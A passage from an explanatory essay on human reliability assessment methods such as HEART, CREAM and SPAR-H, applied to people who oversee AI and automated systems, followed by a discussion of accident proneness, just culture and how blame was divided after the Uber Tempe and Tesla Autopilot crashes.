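where E is the maximum effect of a condition and p its assessed proportion. If p is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the condition has no effect. If p is 1, the bracket equals E.

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company compares AI-written summaries of claims with the original files. She does this all day, so the analyst classes it as a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs relatively little skill, with a base probability of error of 0.02. Two conditions make errors more likely. She has too little time to detect and correct errors, which has a maximum effect of 11, and she gets poor feedback from the system, which has a maximum effect of 4. The analyst judges that a fifth of the first effect and half of the second apply.

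- Time shortage: (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3
- Poor feedback: (4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5
- Error probability: 0.02 × 3 × 2.5 = 0.15

If this is the chance that she approves a faulty summary, she approves about 15 of every 100 faulty ones. Giving her enough time would lower the probability to 0.05, and better feedback alone would lower it to 0.06. But HEART produces only one probability, so the analyst cannot tell from it whether a rushed clerk approves more faulty summaries or sends back more sound ones.

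The base probability is uncertain, with a published range of 0.007 (5th percentile) to 0.045 (95th percentile). With the same multipliers, the clerk's error probability could be from 5 to 34 per cent.

The assessed proportions matter at least as much. The table below changes only the proportion for time shortage.

| Assessed proportion for time shortage | Multiplier | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
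| 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.55 |

It is hard to say what a fifth of a time shortage is, and an analyst could defend a proportion of 0.1 or 0.4 about as well as 0.2. HFIDTC (2003), a British defence research centre, reports in a review of design methods that there is little published guidance on choosing these proportions and that analysts differ considerably in how they choose them.

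### Other choices behind the number

The analyst also has to decide what type of task the clerk is doing. Another of HEART's types, a fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention, describes her job about as well. Its base probability is 0.09, which the same multipliers raise to 0.675. But this description already includes haste, so an analyst who also applies the multiplier for time shortage has probably counted haste twice. Without that multiplier, the estimate is 0.225. Bell and Holroyd list such double counting among the method's weaknesses.

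A copying error can have the same effect. HFIDTC's table of task types lists several descriptions one row too high, so the clerk's type of task appears beside 0.09 instead of 0.02. Readers can detect the error only by comparing the table with Bell and Holroyd, who give 0.003 for a procedural task that HFIDTC places at 0.02. Anyone using the misprinted table for the clerk's base probability would conclude that she misses two thirds of the faults.

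The result also depends on how many conditions the analyst thinks of. In a worked example that both reviews reproduce, an operator follows a procedure with a base error probability of 0.003. The operator is inexperienced, has to use a technique opposite to a familiar one, and misjudges the risk. Bell and Holroyd include only these three conditions and get 0.11. HFIDTC's version adds conflicting objectives and low morale, and gives 0.27. Each condition multiplies the probability by at least 1, so adding conditions can never lower the estimate if the judgements about the others stay the same.

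Bell and Holroyd add that HEART's users get little information about how finely to divide a task. Suppose the analyst splits the clerk's job into reading the file, comparing it with the summary and deciding whether to approve. If each step had an error probability of 0.15 and any one error made the check fail, the probability of a failed check would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39 per cent.

### Starting from the conditions

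Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, objected that methods which divide tasks into ever smaller steps have no objective rule for when to stop. Analysts can get lost in subtasks and then attach working conditions wherever convenient. He thought analysts should pay much more attention to the context in which people make decisions.

Dougherty's main example is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in the United States, where operators departed from an emergency procedure because they believed another plan was better. Their plan worked, but the regulator shut the plant down for 14 months over the violation. The utility later changed the procedure to match what the operators had done. An analyst who treated every departure from procedure as an error would have classified what he considers the best available action as an error.

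Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), from 1998, starts from the conditions. In the basic version, the analyst rates each of nine "common performance conditions" as improving reliability, reducing it or making no significant difference. These include the adequacy of the organisation, the working conditions and the quality of crew collaboration. After adjusting for conditions that affect one another, the analyst counts how many improve reliability and how many reduce it. The two counts determine which of four modes of control the person is probably in, and each mode has a range of error probabilities.

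| Mode of control | How the person chooses what to do next | Error probability | Share of possible ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Haphazardly, with no chance to think | 0.1 to 1 | 7% |
| Opportunistic | By habit or superficial features, with little planning | 0.01 to 0.5 | 37% |
| Tactical | By following a procedure, with some deviations | 0.001 to 0.1 | 52% |
| Strategic | By considering wider goals, with enough time | 0.000005 to 0.01 | 4% |

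The last column comes from *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, in which Bedford and Bayley (2008) worked through all 31,104 combinations of ratings. They counted each combination once, so the shares do not show how common the modes are in real work.

The insurance clerk would be in the tactical mode if she checked each summary against a list of points, and in the opportunistic mode if she approved whatever resembled the last hundred summaries. The modes are useful for describing how a person's work changes under pressure, and they have some experimental support. Stanton et al., in *Testing Hollnagels Contextual Control Model*, had teams run a simulated energy distribution system and could reliably classify their behaviour into the four modes. The teams also moved between neighbouring modes in the order Hollnagel had proposed. These results support the modes as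 descriptions, but the probabilities attached to them need separate evidence.

The ranges are wide. A manager learns little from being told that the clerk's error probability is between 1 and 50 per cent, though this may reflect what the analyst knows more fairly than HEART's 15 per cent. The basic version also gives the same range for any two tasks done under the same conditions, even if one is much harder than the other.

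The extended version of CREAM takes the task into account. The analyst picks the most likely of 13 types of failure in observing, interpreting, planning or acting, looks up its base probability, and multiplies this by weights for the conditions. Conditions affect the probability much as they do in HEART, except that they can also lower it.

Bedford and Bayley found that the basic and extended versions often disagree. All 13 probabilities from the extended version fell within the basic version's range for less than 1 per cent of the combinations. On average, about 70 per cent of the 13 fell within it. Some disagreement was unavoidable, because the base probabilities for failures of observation differ by a factor of up to 70 and the weights for the conditions change them all equally, but the range for scrambled control spans only a factor of 10. Hollnagel had offered his numbers as plausible,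 not definitive, and this result is a good reason to treat them that way.

### How well analysts estimate real error rates

In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested three methods on thirty tasks whose real error rates were known. They asked thirty practitioners to estimate the error probability of each task without seeing the true value. Ten used HEART, ten used the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which breaks tasks down in great detail, and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method from the nuclear industry. According to Bell and Holroyd, the estimates correlated significantly with the true values for all three methods, and no method did better than the others. The researchers also found that practitioners' consistency in applying all three could be improved.

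HFIDTC reports that the correlation was significant for 23 of the 30 practitioners. Some of the other seven may have missed significance by chance, since thirty tasks is a small sample. But a company usually hires one analyst and can't easily tell whether that person is like the seven.

A correlation shows only that an analyst tends to give higher estimates for tasks with higher error rates. It could be perfect even if every estimate were ten times too low. *Estimating the impact of label design*, which applies HEART to drug labels, also gives figures for precision in Kirwan's study. They range from 60 to 87 per cent, with an average of 72. The meaning of these figures depends on how far an estimate may be from the true rate and still count as precise. If a factor of ten is allowed, the estimate of 0.15 would be precise whether the clerk missed 2 per cent of faults or all of them.

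Simulators allow a more realistic test, because researchers can compare predictions with what trained crews do in a simulated emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an international study that compared several methods' predictions with data from simulated ruptures of a steam generator tube. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, cite it among the validation studies that support HEART. They conclude that quick HEART assessments broadly agree with known data and give insights equivalent to those of more complicated methods. Their assessment is not independent, because Williams invented HEART and his company partly funded the paper.

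Simulator studies also have trouble with rare errors. If twenty crews each faced an emergency once and none of them failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (at that rate, twenty successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty). The result would be consistent with a predicted failure rate of 1 in 10 and with one of 1 in 10,000. These methods are therefore hard to validate for the rare errors that nuclear engineers most want to predict.

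### Where the multipliers come from

Williams chose the original multipliers in the 1980s, when much less research was available. To check them, Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and other sources, but only 180 papers met their criteria, which included usable error data and at least ten participants in each condition. They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions were fit for purpose. New evidence supported some of the multipliers, but for others they found only that nothing new challenged them.

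They revised six multipliers and added two conditions, distraction and time of day. Distraction can multiply errors by up to 4 and time of day by up to 2.4, with people most reliable at around 16:00 and least reliable at around 03:00. Most of the revisions were small, but the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures rose from 1.2 to 3. If the insurance clerk also had to work with a thoroughly inconsistent display, her error probability would be 0.18 with the old multiplier and 0.45 with the new one.

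The multipliers for boredom and time pressure, which Bell and Williams put at about 1.4 and 11, are especially important for oversight. An analyst using these values would nearly always prioritize giving overseers more time over making their work less monotonous. Bainbridge, by contrast, saw monotony as a basic obstacle to monitoring. The two views may be compatible, since an overseer can have ample time and still fail to look. But Bell and Williams acknowledge that technology is making some jobs more boring and that researchers have too little data on meaningless work. A multiplier can be low because few people have measured the effect.

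### When conditions combine

HEART multiplies the effects of conditions together, which assumes that each condition changes the chance of error by the same proportion whatever the others are. That assumption is often doubtful. If the clerk has no time to think about her mistakes, better feedback may do little for her until she also has more time. In the earlier bell-curve example, the two changes together raised the error rate by far less than the product of their separate effects.

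Multiplying the effects of conditions can also produce a probability above 1, which is impossible. One of HEART's conditions is unfamiliarity with an important situation that is new or occurs infrequently, which can multiply the chance of error by up to 17. This could well apply to a clerk who almost never sees a faulty summary. Applying the full effect gives her an error probability of 2.55, which the analyst must reduce to 1. Giving her enough time would then lower the probability by only 15 per cent, from 1 to 0.85, whereas it lowered her original error probability by two thirds.

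SPAR-H, a method that US researchers developed for the NRC, avoids impossible answers with a different formula:

error probability = (base × M) / [base × (M − 1) + 1]

Here M is the product of all the multipliers. The formula multiplies the odds of an error (the chance of an error divided by the chance of none) by M, so the resulting probability can never exceed 1. With the clerk's original figures it gives 0.13, close to HEART's 0.15. With the extra factor of 17, it gives 0.72. The two formulas agree fairly well when errors are rare but diverge when conditions are bad. Agreement between the methods is weak evidence that either is right, because SPAR-H's developers adapted its task types and conditions from HEART, CREAM and other methods.

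Better data would help, and the NRC has compiled tables of human error data, including one on the combined effects of several conditions. But the formula leaves out some effects. After Uber removed the second operator from its test cars, a HEART analyst could have applied a multiplier of up to 3 for the lack of independent checking, but the formula would not have accounted for supervisors also losing a source of reports. French, Adhikari and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, concluded that no method yet incorporated everything researchers understood about individuals, teams and organisations.

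### Ranking the remedies

Defenders of these methods can accept most of this criticism and still argue that the methods help managers choose between remedies. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing for practitioners, acknowledges that some of the methods are not fully validated, but lists among their advantages that they lead to recommendations and force attention onto safety-critical tasks.

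The algebra supports part of this defence. Removing a condition divides the error probability by that condition's bracket, whatever the base probability is. In the clerk's case, more time divides it by 3 and better feedback by 2.5, so more time is the better remedy whether the true base probability is 0.002 or 0.04.

The assessed proportions do not cancel out in this way. More time is the better remedy only if 10 × p₁ is greater than 3 × p₂, where p₁ is the proportion for time shortage and p₂ the proportion for poor feedback. With p₂ at 0.5, the ranking reverses when p₁ falls below 0.15. An analyst who judged the time shortage to be 0.1 instead of 0.2 would therefore tell the company to improve the feedback. A manager should check whether such a small change in the proportions would reverse the recommendation and, if so, treat the remedies as tied.

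Kirwan's study gives this defence less support than it seems to. It showed that practitioners could roughly rank different tasks by how often people make errors in them, which does not show that they can rank remedies for a single task. Testing that would require removing one condition at a time and counting the errors again.

### Numbers for AI oversight

None of HEART's task types fits the job of checking an AI system well. One type covers responding correctly to a system command with the help of an automated supervisory system that interprets the situation accurately. It is unsuitable because an overseer is there in case the AI system's interpretation is inaccurate. An organisation that chose this type would start from a base error probability of 0.00002, a thousand times lower than the clerk's 0.02. Even the clerk's figure may be too low, since Fleck and Mitroff's observers missed 10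 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one.

Researchers have begun to connect human reliability assessment with work on AI. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) covers both, and its references include work on error assessment for autonomous cargo ships that people and machines operate jointly. However, researchers who study AI oversight often assume an error rate for the overseer rather than deriving it from working conditions.

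*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in the US food assistance programme. It assumes that AI flags 80 per cent of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors it flags, so 64 per cent of detectable errors are corrected. Lowering either the AI's rate or the reviewers' rate to 60 per cent has the same effect. The share corrected falls to 48 per cent, and reviewing only AI-flagged cases reaches the study's target in 17 jurisdictions.

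The researchers varied the AI system's detection rate and the reviewers' success rate separately, but in practice the two may be connected. In the simulation, when the AI system detects more errors, it also produces more false flags for people to review. The extra work could leave reviewers short of time, which is one of the most harmful conditions in HEART. If detection rose from 80 to 100 per cent while the reviewers' success fell from 80 to 64 per cent, the share of detectable errors corrected would stay at 64 per cent.

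Accuracy alone is a poor guide to overseers' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, one needed 39.2 per cent human review and the other 29.6 per cent. With the same staff, overseers of the first system would have about a quarter less time for each review.

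Assuming independence is also a problem when analysts combine the overseer's reliability with the machine's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a person who identifies 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70 per cent. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, of hazards. If the assistant misses everything the person misses, they both miss 20 per cent and the assistant adds nothing. The paper's case for adding an AI system depends on the person and the system making different kinds of error. An organisation would have to check whether this is true of its own staff and system.

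Measurement could also replace some of the judgement in HEART. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists conditions for effective human review, with an indicator for each. The indicator for time compares how long reviews usually take with how long the reviewer has. The paper gives no error probabilities, but an analyst with records of these times would have some evidence for choosing between 0.1 and 0.4 as the proportion for time shortage.

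An organisation could measure the error rate of many AI overseers directly. Nuclear engineers need estimates because their operators rarely face emergencies, whereas the insurance clerk may check hundreds of summaries in a day. If she missed 15 of 100 summaries known to be faulty, her error rate under those conditions would be 15 per cent, give or take about 7 percentage points. HEART gave a range of 5 to 34 per cent for her, before allowing for any disagreement about the proportions.

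## What depends on the individual, and what the individual answers for

If the insurance company measured the error rates of twenty clerks who do the same job, some of the difference between them would be luck. Suppose all twenty are equally good, and each misses 15 per cent of faulty summaries in the long run. In a test with 100 faulty summaries each, the unluckiest clerk would typically miss about 22 and the luckiest about 8. Managers have to know how much variation luck alone would produce before they can judge how much depends on the individual, and whether to replace the worst clerk rather than first spend money on working conditions.

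### Accident proneness and chance

Researchers have argued for more than a century about how much accidents depend on the individual. In 1919 Greenwood and Woods found that workers who had more accidents in one period tended to have more in another, which suggested that some people are accident-prone.

Chance alone makes some people look accident-prone. Imagine 1,000 people who share exactly the same risk and average 0.5 accidents each in a year. If one accident does not affect the chance of another, the numbers follow the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events:

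people with k accidents = 1,000 × e^(−0.5) × 0.5^k / k!

| Accidents in the year | People | Accidents they account for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 607 | 0 |
| 1 | 303 | 303 |
| 2 | 76 | 152 |
| 3 | 13 | 38 |
| 4 or more | 2 | 7 |

About 9 per cent of these people have two or more accidents, and together they have 197 of the 500 accidents, or 39 per cent. A manager who saw only these totals might dismiss all 90 of them. But since everyone runs the same risk, their replacements would have about 45 accidents the next year, the same number expected of the original 90 had they stayed.

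A better test is whether the same people go on having accidents. According to af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2019), in *Bus driver accident record; stability over time, exposure and culpability*, researchers measured how strongly people's accident counts in one period correlate with their counts in another in more than thirty papers over the sixty years after 1919. The correlations were generally positive but so weak that critics doubted the tendency to have repeated accidents mattered, and interest declined. Interest later revived, and in *Accident proneness, does it exist?*, Visser, Pijl and colleagues (2007) reviewed 79 articles and concluded that more people have repeated accidents than chance would produce.

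### The bus drivers of Uppsala

Af Wåhlberg and Dorn studied drivers at a bus company in Uppsala, Sweden. The company required drivers to report every mishap and checked its buses daily for damage, so its records were unusually complete. Most drivers rotated among dozens of similar routes, so it is unlikely that some had many crashes simply because they drove on worse roads.

The 133 drivers who stayed for twelve years averaged 3.49 crashes each. If they had all run the same risk, the standard deviation would have been about 1.87, the square root of the average. It was 2.93, so the drivers differed by more than chance would explain. Based on the extra spread, the estimated standard deviation of their underlying crash rates is about 65 per cent of the average rate.

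Differences of this size need not produce a strong correlation from one year to the next, because most drivers have no crash at all in a given year. If each driver's underlying rate never changes, the expected correlation between two periods of t years is

correlation = v × t / (m + v × t)

where m is the average number of crashes per driver per year (0.29) and v is the variance of the underlying yearly rates (0.035).

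| Length of each period | Correlation if rates never change | Correlation found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 2 years | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 3 years | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 6 years | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Both columns come from the same drivers, so the close fit is not independent confirmation. But it supports af Wåhlberg and Dorn's main point, that correlations in short studies are weak mostly because the studies count too few accidents. As the critics argued, one year's record is weak evidence about a driver, but they were wrong to infer that drivers hardly differ.

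Exposure explains only a little of the stability. Drivers who work longer hours have more chances to crash, and many at this company worked part-time. In a second group, whose hours were recorded, the correlation between two four-year periods was 0.31 for crashes and 0.27 for crashes per hour. This small drop may itself be an artefact, because one crash gives a part-timer an extremely high hourly rate. According to af Wåhlberg and Dorn, removing ten more such cases would have raised the correlations above the originals.

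They also expected stronger correlations for crashes in which the driver bore some responsibility, since the others should be closer to random. The correlations were slightly weaker in most comparisons. This does not refute their idea, because the analysis excluded a third of the crashes and smaller counts weaken a correlation. But it does not support a manager's hope of finding the bad drivers by looking only at the crashes that were their fault.

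Experience was one of the differences between drivers. In the company's 2001 records, drivers with longer service had somewhat fewer crashes they were responsible for (a correlation of −0.15). Experience is a characteristic of the individual, but an employer can influence it through training and by giving people reasons to stay.

If the company replaced every driver who had five or more crashes in six years with an average driver, it would prevent about 8 per cent of its crashes in the next six. This estimate assumes that the underlying crash rates follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that statisticians often use for this purpose. About one driver in thirteen would then be replaced. This group would average six crashes in the first six years and about 3.5 in the next six, twice as many as the average driver. The estimate is rough and probably too low, because it is based on drivers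 who stayed for twelve years, and others may have left after a bad run. For comparison, crashes fell by about 4 per cent a year during the study, or more than 20 per cent in six years.

Criticism of the idea of accident proneness is therefore only partly justified. People in the same job do differ in lasting ways, but these differences are hard to see in an individual's record, and acting on them prevents far fewer accidents than the raw totals suggest.

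### When experience helps an overseer

The bus drivers all did the same job, so we cannot tell from their records whether the differences would have been larger or smaller in another job. In a well-known 2023 experiment that bears on this, Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists with different amounts of experience to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were correct, the groups did about equally well. Wrong suggestions made every group much less accurate, but affected the most experienced readers least.

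Experience mattered mainly when the system was wrong. An organisation that compared its readers on ordinary days, with a system that is nearly always right, would probably conclude that they were interchangeable. It could find out which readers resist bad advice only by testing them with wrong suggestions. Even then, choosing the best readers would not have solved the problem, because they too did much worse when the suggestions were wrong.

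Experience protects people against some weaknesses more than others. Caruso and colleagues found that rare targets affect professionals about as much as novices. A radiologist may therefore be as likely as a novice to say "nothing there" when cancers are rare, even if she knows enough to reject a wrong suggestion about a lump she is looking at.

### Could any evidence count against the mismatch account?

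Some defenders of the new view reject the idea of bad performance altogether. In *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, Dekker argues that people do only what makes sense to them given what they know at the time. He concludes that human error does not exist as a separate category of performance.

This invites the objection that the account fits any outcome. On this account, a pilot's actions made sense whether she landed safely or crashed, and an investigator who searches long enough after a crash will find some condition that explains why. Dekker strengthens the objection by writing that after an accident there is no truth, "only versions". If no version can be wrong, an organisation has no reason to spend money on changes based on any one of them.

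Rasmussen's version of the account is easier to test. As in the B-17 case, the evidence is whether errors cluster in a few people and whether they become rarer when only the task changes. The Uppsala records are some evidence against a version in which only conditions matter, and would have been strong evidence against it if a dozen drivers had caused most of the crashes year after year.

Dekker makes one exception, for actions that would not make sense even to similar people in the same situation. He attributes these to sabotage or psychiatric disorder, both of which he considers extremely rare. This leaves out ordinary carelessness and people who knowingly take a risk without good reason. The Uber operator at Tempe was not a saboteur, and nobody has attributed her conduct to mental illness. If she was watching a television show, as investigators concluded, it is hard to place her in Dekker's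 scheme.

### Incompetence and recklessness

Critics also object that the mismatch account excuses people who are bad at their jobs or indifferent to danger. Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, quotes a book that says the system must identify and contain "rogue pilots" who put their egos above everyone's safety. He also quotes an *Aviation Week* editor who wanted mechanics to have some fear of prosecution. The editor was writing about ValuJet flight 592, which crashed near Miami, killing 110 people, after oxygen generators in its cargo hold caught fire. Employees of SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had sent the generators without safety caps on their firing pins, and prosecutors charged some of those employees.

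Dekker answers with details of the job. Seventy-two people logged 910 hours replacing the generators. Their work card required them to fit a cap if a generator "has not been expended". Most of the generators they removed were "expired" (too old to use) but not "expended" (fired). Many of the mechanics spoke Spanish as their first language and had to apply this distinction in English. There were also no caps available in Miami.

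This is a good answer to anyone who says the mechanics were uniquely careless, since dozens of people worked on the job and nobody could have fitted a cap that wasn't there. But it explains only why the caps were missing, not why the generators left the workshop without them. An investigator would need to ask who knew the caps were missing and could have stopped the shipment. Some of those people may have had a good deal of control.

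Rule-breaking is weak evidence of recklessness when everyone does it. In research on aircraft maintenance that Dekker cites, a third of jobs could not be completed by following the formal procedures, and almost all mechanics used unofficial documents. An employer who punished one of these mechanics after an accident would be punishing him for the accident rather than for breaking the rule, because his colleagues broke the same rule without an accident. This defence depends on the mechanics' purpose, which was to get aircraft repaired, so it does not extend to every violation.

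### Safety-II and the question of remedies

A third complaint is that the newer approaches offer few tested remedies. This complaint is mainly about Safety-II, Hollnagel's name for studying how everyday work usually goes right, which he contrasts with Safety-I, the effort to prevent things from going wrong. Dominic Cooper, a safety researcher and consultant, argues in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* that Safety-II lacks evidence that it makes workplaces safer. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a caricature. She argues that safety engineers have long designed whole systems to control hazards and never merely counted failures.

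Read and colleagues note that proponents of Safety-II describe it as a complement to the older methods, and mainly want managers and regulators to pay more attention to normal variation in performance. This only partly answers Leveson's objection, because if engineers already did much of this, the new label adds less than it appears to. It does not answer Cooper's objection at all, because advice can complement existing practice and still achieve nothing.

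A better reply is that the mismatch account is decades older than Safety-II and does not depend on it. Some of its remedies have also been tested in experiments, such as the correction key that let Fleck and Mitroff's observers undo many of their misses. Cooper's demand for evidence is fair, and organisations should apply it to each remedy separately, including the traditional ones. Dekker, for example, calls the threat of punishment "invariably counterproductive", but he cites only a single page in *Aviation Week* for the claim that operators stop reporting.

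### Should people stop saying "human error"?

Specialists could stop using the term "human error" if it misleads people, but Read and colleagues see drawbacks in both dropping and keeping it. The term is familiar to everyone and has probably helped ergonomists explain their work to outsiders, but its simplicity can have unintended consequences for safety and justice. Systems thinking has yet to reach the media or the courts, and mixed messages from specialists about whether human error is a useful idea could damage the discipline.

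In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker argues that "complacency", "non-compliance" and "loss of situation awareness" are new names for human error. An investigator who writes that a pilot lost situation awareness is only saying that the pilot failed to notice something that later proved important. By this standard, the NTSB's "automation complacency" does not explain why the Uber operator looked away.

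This is a good point, but it weakens the case for abolishing the term "human error", because if investigators turn each replacement into a judgement, a ban will only move the judgement to the next phrase. People also need a way to say that a pilot raised the wheels when he meant to raise the flaps, and most pilots would call that an error. The term does little harm in a description of what happened, but recording it as the cause on a report form does more, because it tends to end the inquiry.

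### The substitution test and just culture

A manager who accepts that poor lighting caused an operator to open the wrong valve still has to decide whether to discipline the operator. One widely used method is the substitution test, which Reason described in his 1997 book on organisational accidents and credited to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone of similar training and experience who knows only what the person knew at the time. If the substitute would probably have done the same, blaming the person serves little purpose, and the investigator should look for a fault in the job.

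The test needs careful wording for occasional errors. Suppose every competent pilot picks the wrong lever once in fifty landings. A substitute would probably have picked the right one on the night of the crash, so the pilot who crashed fails the test. But over a few months nearly every substitute would have made the same mistake, and eventually one of them would have crashed. For such errors, the investigator should ask whether competent people make them from time to time, not whether they would have made them on that occasion.

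Deliberate acts raise a different difficulty, because a whole group can behave badly. If most drivers on a road speed, a speeding driver passes the test, even though every driver could have slowed down. The result does not show that speeding is acceptable, but the road's owner can learn from it that fining one driver will change little.

The substitution test is part of what safety specialists call a just culture. In an organisation with such a culture, people can report their errors without punishment if a competent colleague might have made them, but they still answer for reckless behaviour. The aim is to keep people reporting problems without tolerating all behaviour. Dekker argued that an organisation cannot do both, because punishing and learning are "mutually exclusive". Punishment treats the culprit as the unusual part of an otherwise safe system, and people who fear it stop bringing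 bad news to their managers.

His argument is persuasive about errors that people could hide. If the insurance clerk expects a reprimand for every faulty summary she approves, she has little reason to mention the one she noticed an hour too late. The argument is weaker where a camera or a log records the conduct anyway. After the Tempe crash, investigators learned a lot about Uber's testing, and prosecutors still charged the operator. Punishment and learning can therefore coexist, although fear may have made some witnesses less open.

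A more practical worry is that the employer usually draws the line, having also chosen the staffing, the tools and the deadlines. Dekker describes a common gap between responsibility and authority, in which an organisation makes operators responsible for safety but gives them competing goals and too few resources to achieve it. An employer who sees only the operator's choices will tend to blame recklessness for what an outsider might attribute to a shortage of staff.

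Automation widens the gap between what depends on the individual and what the individual answers for. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the people around an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if she had little control over what the machine did, and this protects the technology and its makers. An overseer is likely to be blamed in this way because stepping in is already part of her job description.

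### Who answered for Tempe

The prosecutions after the Tempe crash fit Elish's pattern closely. Maricopa County prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in the letter. She returned the question of charges against the operator to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the operator "would or should have seen" that night.

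That recommendation is close to a substitution test for the operator. Nobody published a similar analysis for the company, although it would have been easy to begin one by comparing Uber with another company testing self-driving cars in 2018. Cruise, for example, put two people in each car, while Uber put one. Uber's test unit also had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan, according to Fortune. On staffing, at least, Uber seems to fail the test. Failing it does not make Uber criminally liable, since prosecutors must prove the elements of a particular offence, but it would have been useful to know which element was missing.

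Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023). If she completed it, the court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour. Her lawyer said that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone, and that a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

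The prosecutor's description doesn't match Uber's own procedures, which also required the operator to monitor the system and log events on a tablet. But watching the road was plainly the operator's most important task. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It was not reasonable if she had to wait for the car's alert, but an operator watching the road would have had a few seconds to respond.

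Whether Vasquez passes the substitution test depends on which phone she was looking at, which no jury had to decide because she pleaded guilty. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone on her knee, reading a messaging program that Uber employees used. The NTSB had concluded that she was looking towards her personal phone at the bottom of the console. If her lawyers were right, she was dividing her attention between two parts of her job, and many conscientious operators might have done the same. If the NTSB was right, she had set up a distraction unrelated to her job, and she passes only if streaming was common among her colleagues.

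One can reasonably hold both Vasquez and Uber partly responsible. Uber had more control, since it chose the crew size, switched off Volvo's emergency braking and held the cabin videos. It faced some consequences, settling with Herzberg's family and withdrawing its test cars from Arizona. But the settlement leaves open whether the company broke the law, while Vasquez has a conviction. Prosecutors also pursued the driver first in a later case, charging the person behind the wheel with vehicular manslaughter after a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in California and killed two people in 2019.

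### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury in Miami divided the responsibility differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was injured.

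In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, and The Express Tribune (2025) puts Tesla's share at about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so the verdict did not require him to pay anything.

These percentages add up to 100 because a court has to divide the damages, and they do not measure causes. Tesla showed that the crash would not have happened if McGee had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs argued that a better-designed Autopilot would also have prevented it. If both are right, the causal shares overlap, as they did for the lorry.

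How much a manufacturer pays for its share of fault also depends on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have collected nothing. If McGee had hit a tree and been injured, Tesla could have paid nothing for the same design decisions and the same share of fault.

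The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Fast Company quotes McGee's explanation of why looking down made sense to him: "I trusted the technology too much." He had believed that the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. He said this years later, when he had good reason to share the blame with Tesla, but people do tend to develop this kind of trust in a machine that usually works.

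The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other groups make the case for blaming the driver in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla. McGee was pressing the accelerator and steering with one hand, so he had overridden the car's assistance. The groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the three safeguards were not standard in the industry. They add that braking for hazards outside the lane would have made cars stop for dangers that weren't there, and perhaps caused rear-end collisions.

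The last argument is sound, but it applies to only one of the three safeguards. Blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, for example, cannot cause phantom braking.

The argument from industry custom is that another carmaker in Tesla's place would have sold a similar car, so Tesla should not be singled out. This works like a substitution test for manufacturers, and it has the same weakness as the test has for speeding drivers, because a whole industry can leave out a safeguard it could have provided. Florida courts also use a test that avoids this problem by requiring the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. They judge the design by what was known when the product was made, which gives manufacturers some protection against hindsight. An inquiry into an employer's decisions could use the same two conditions.

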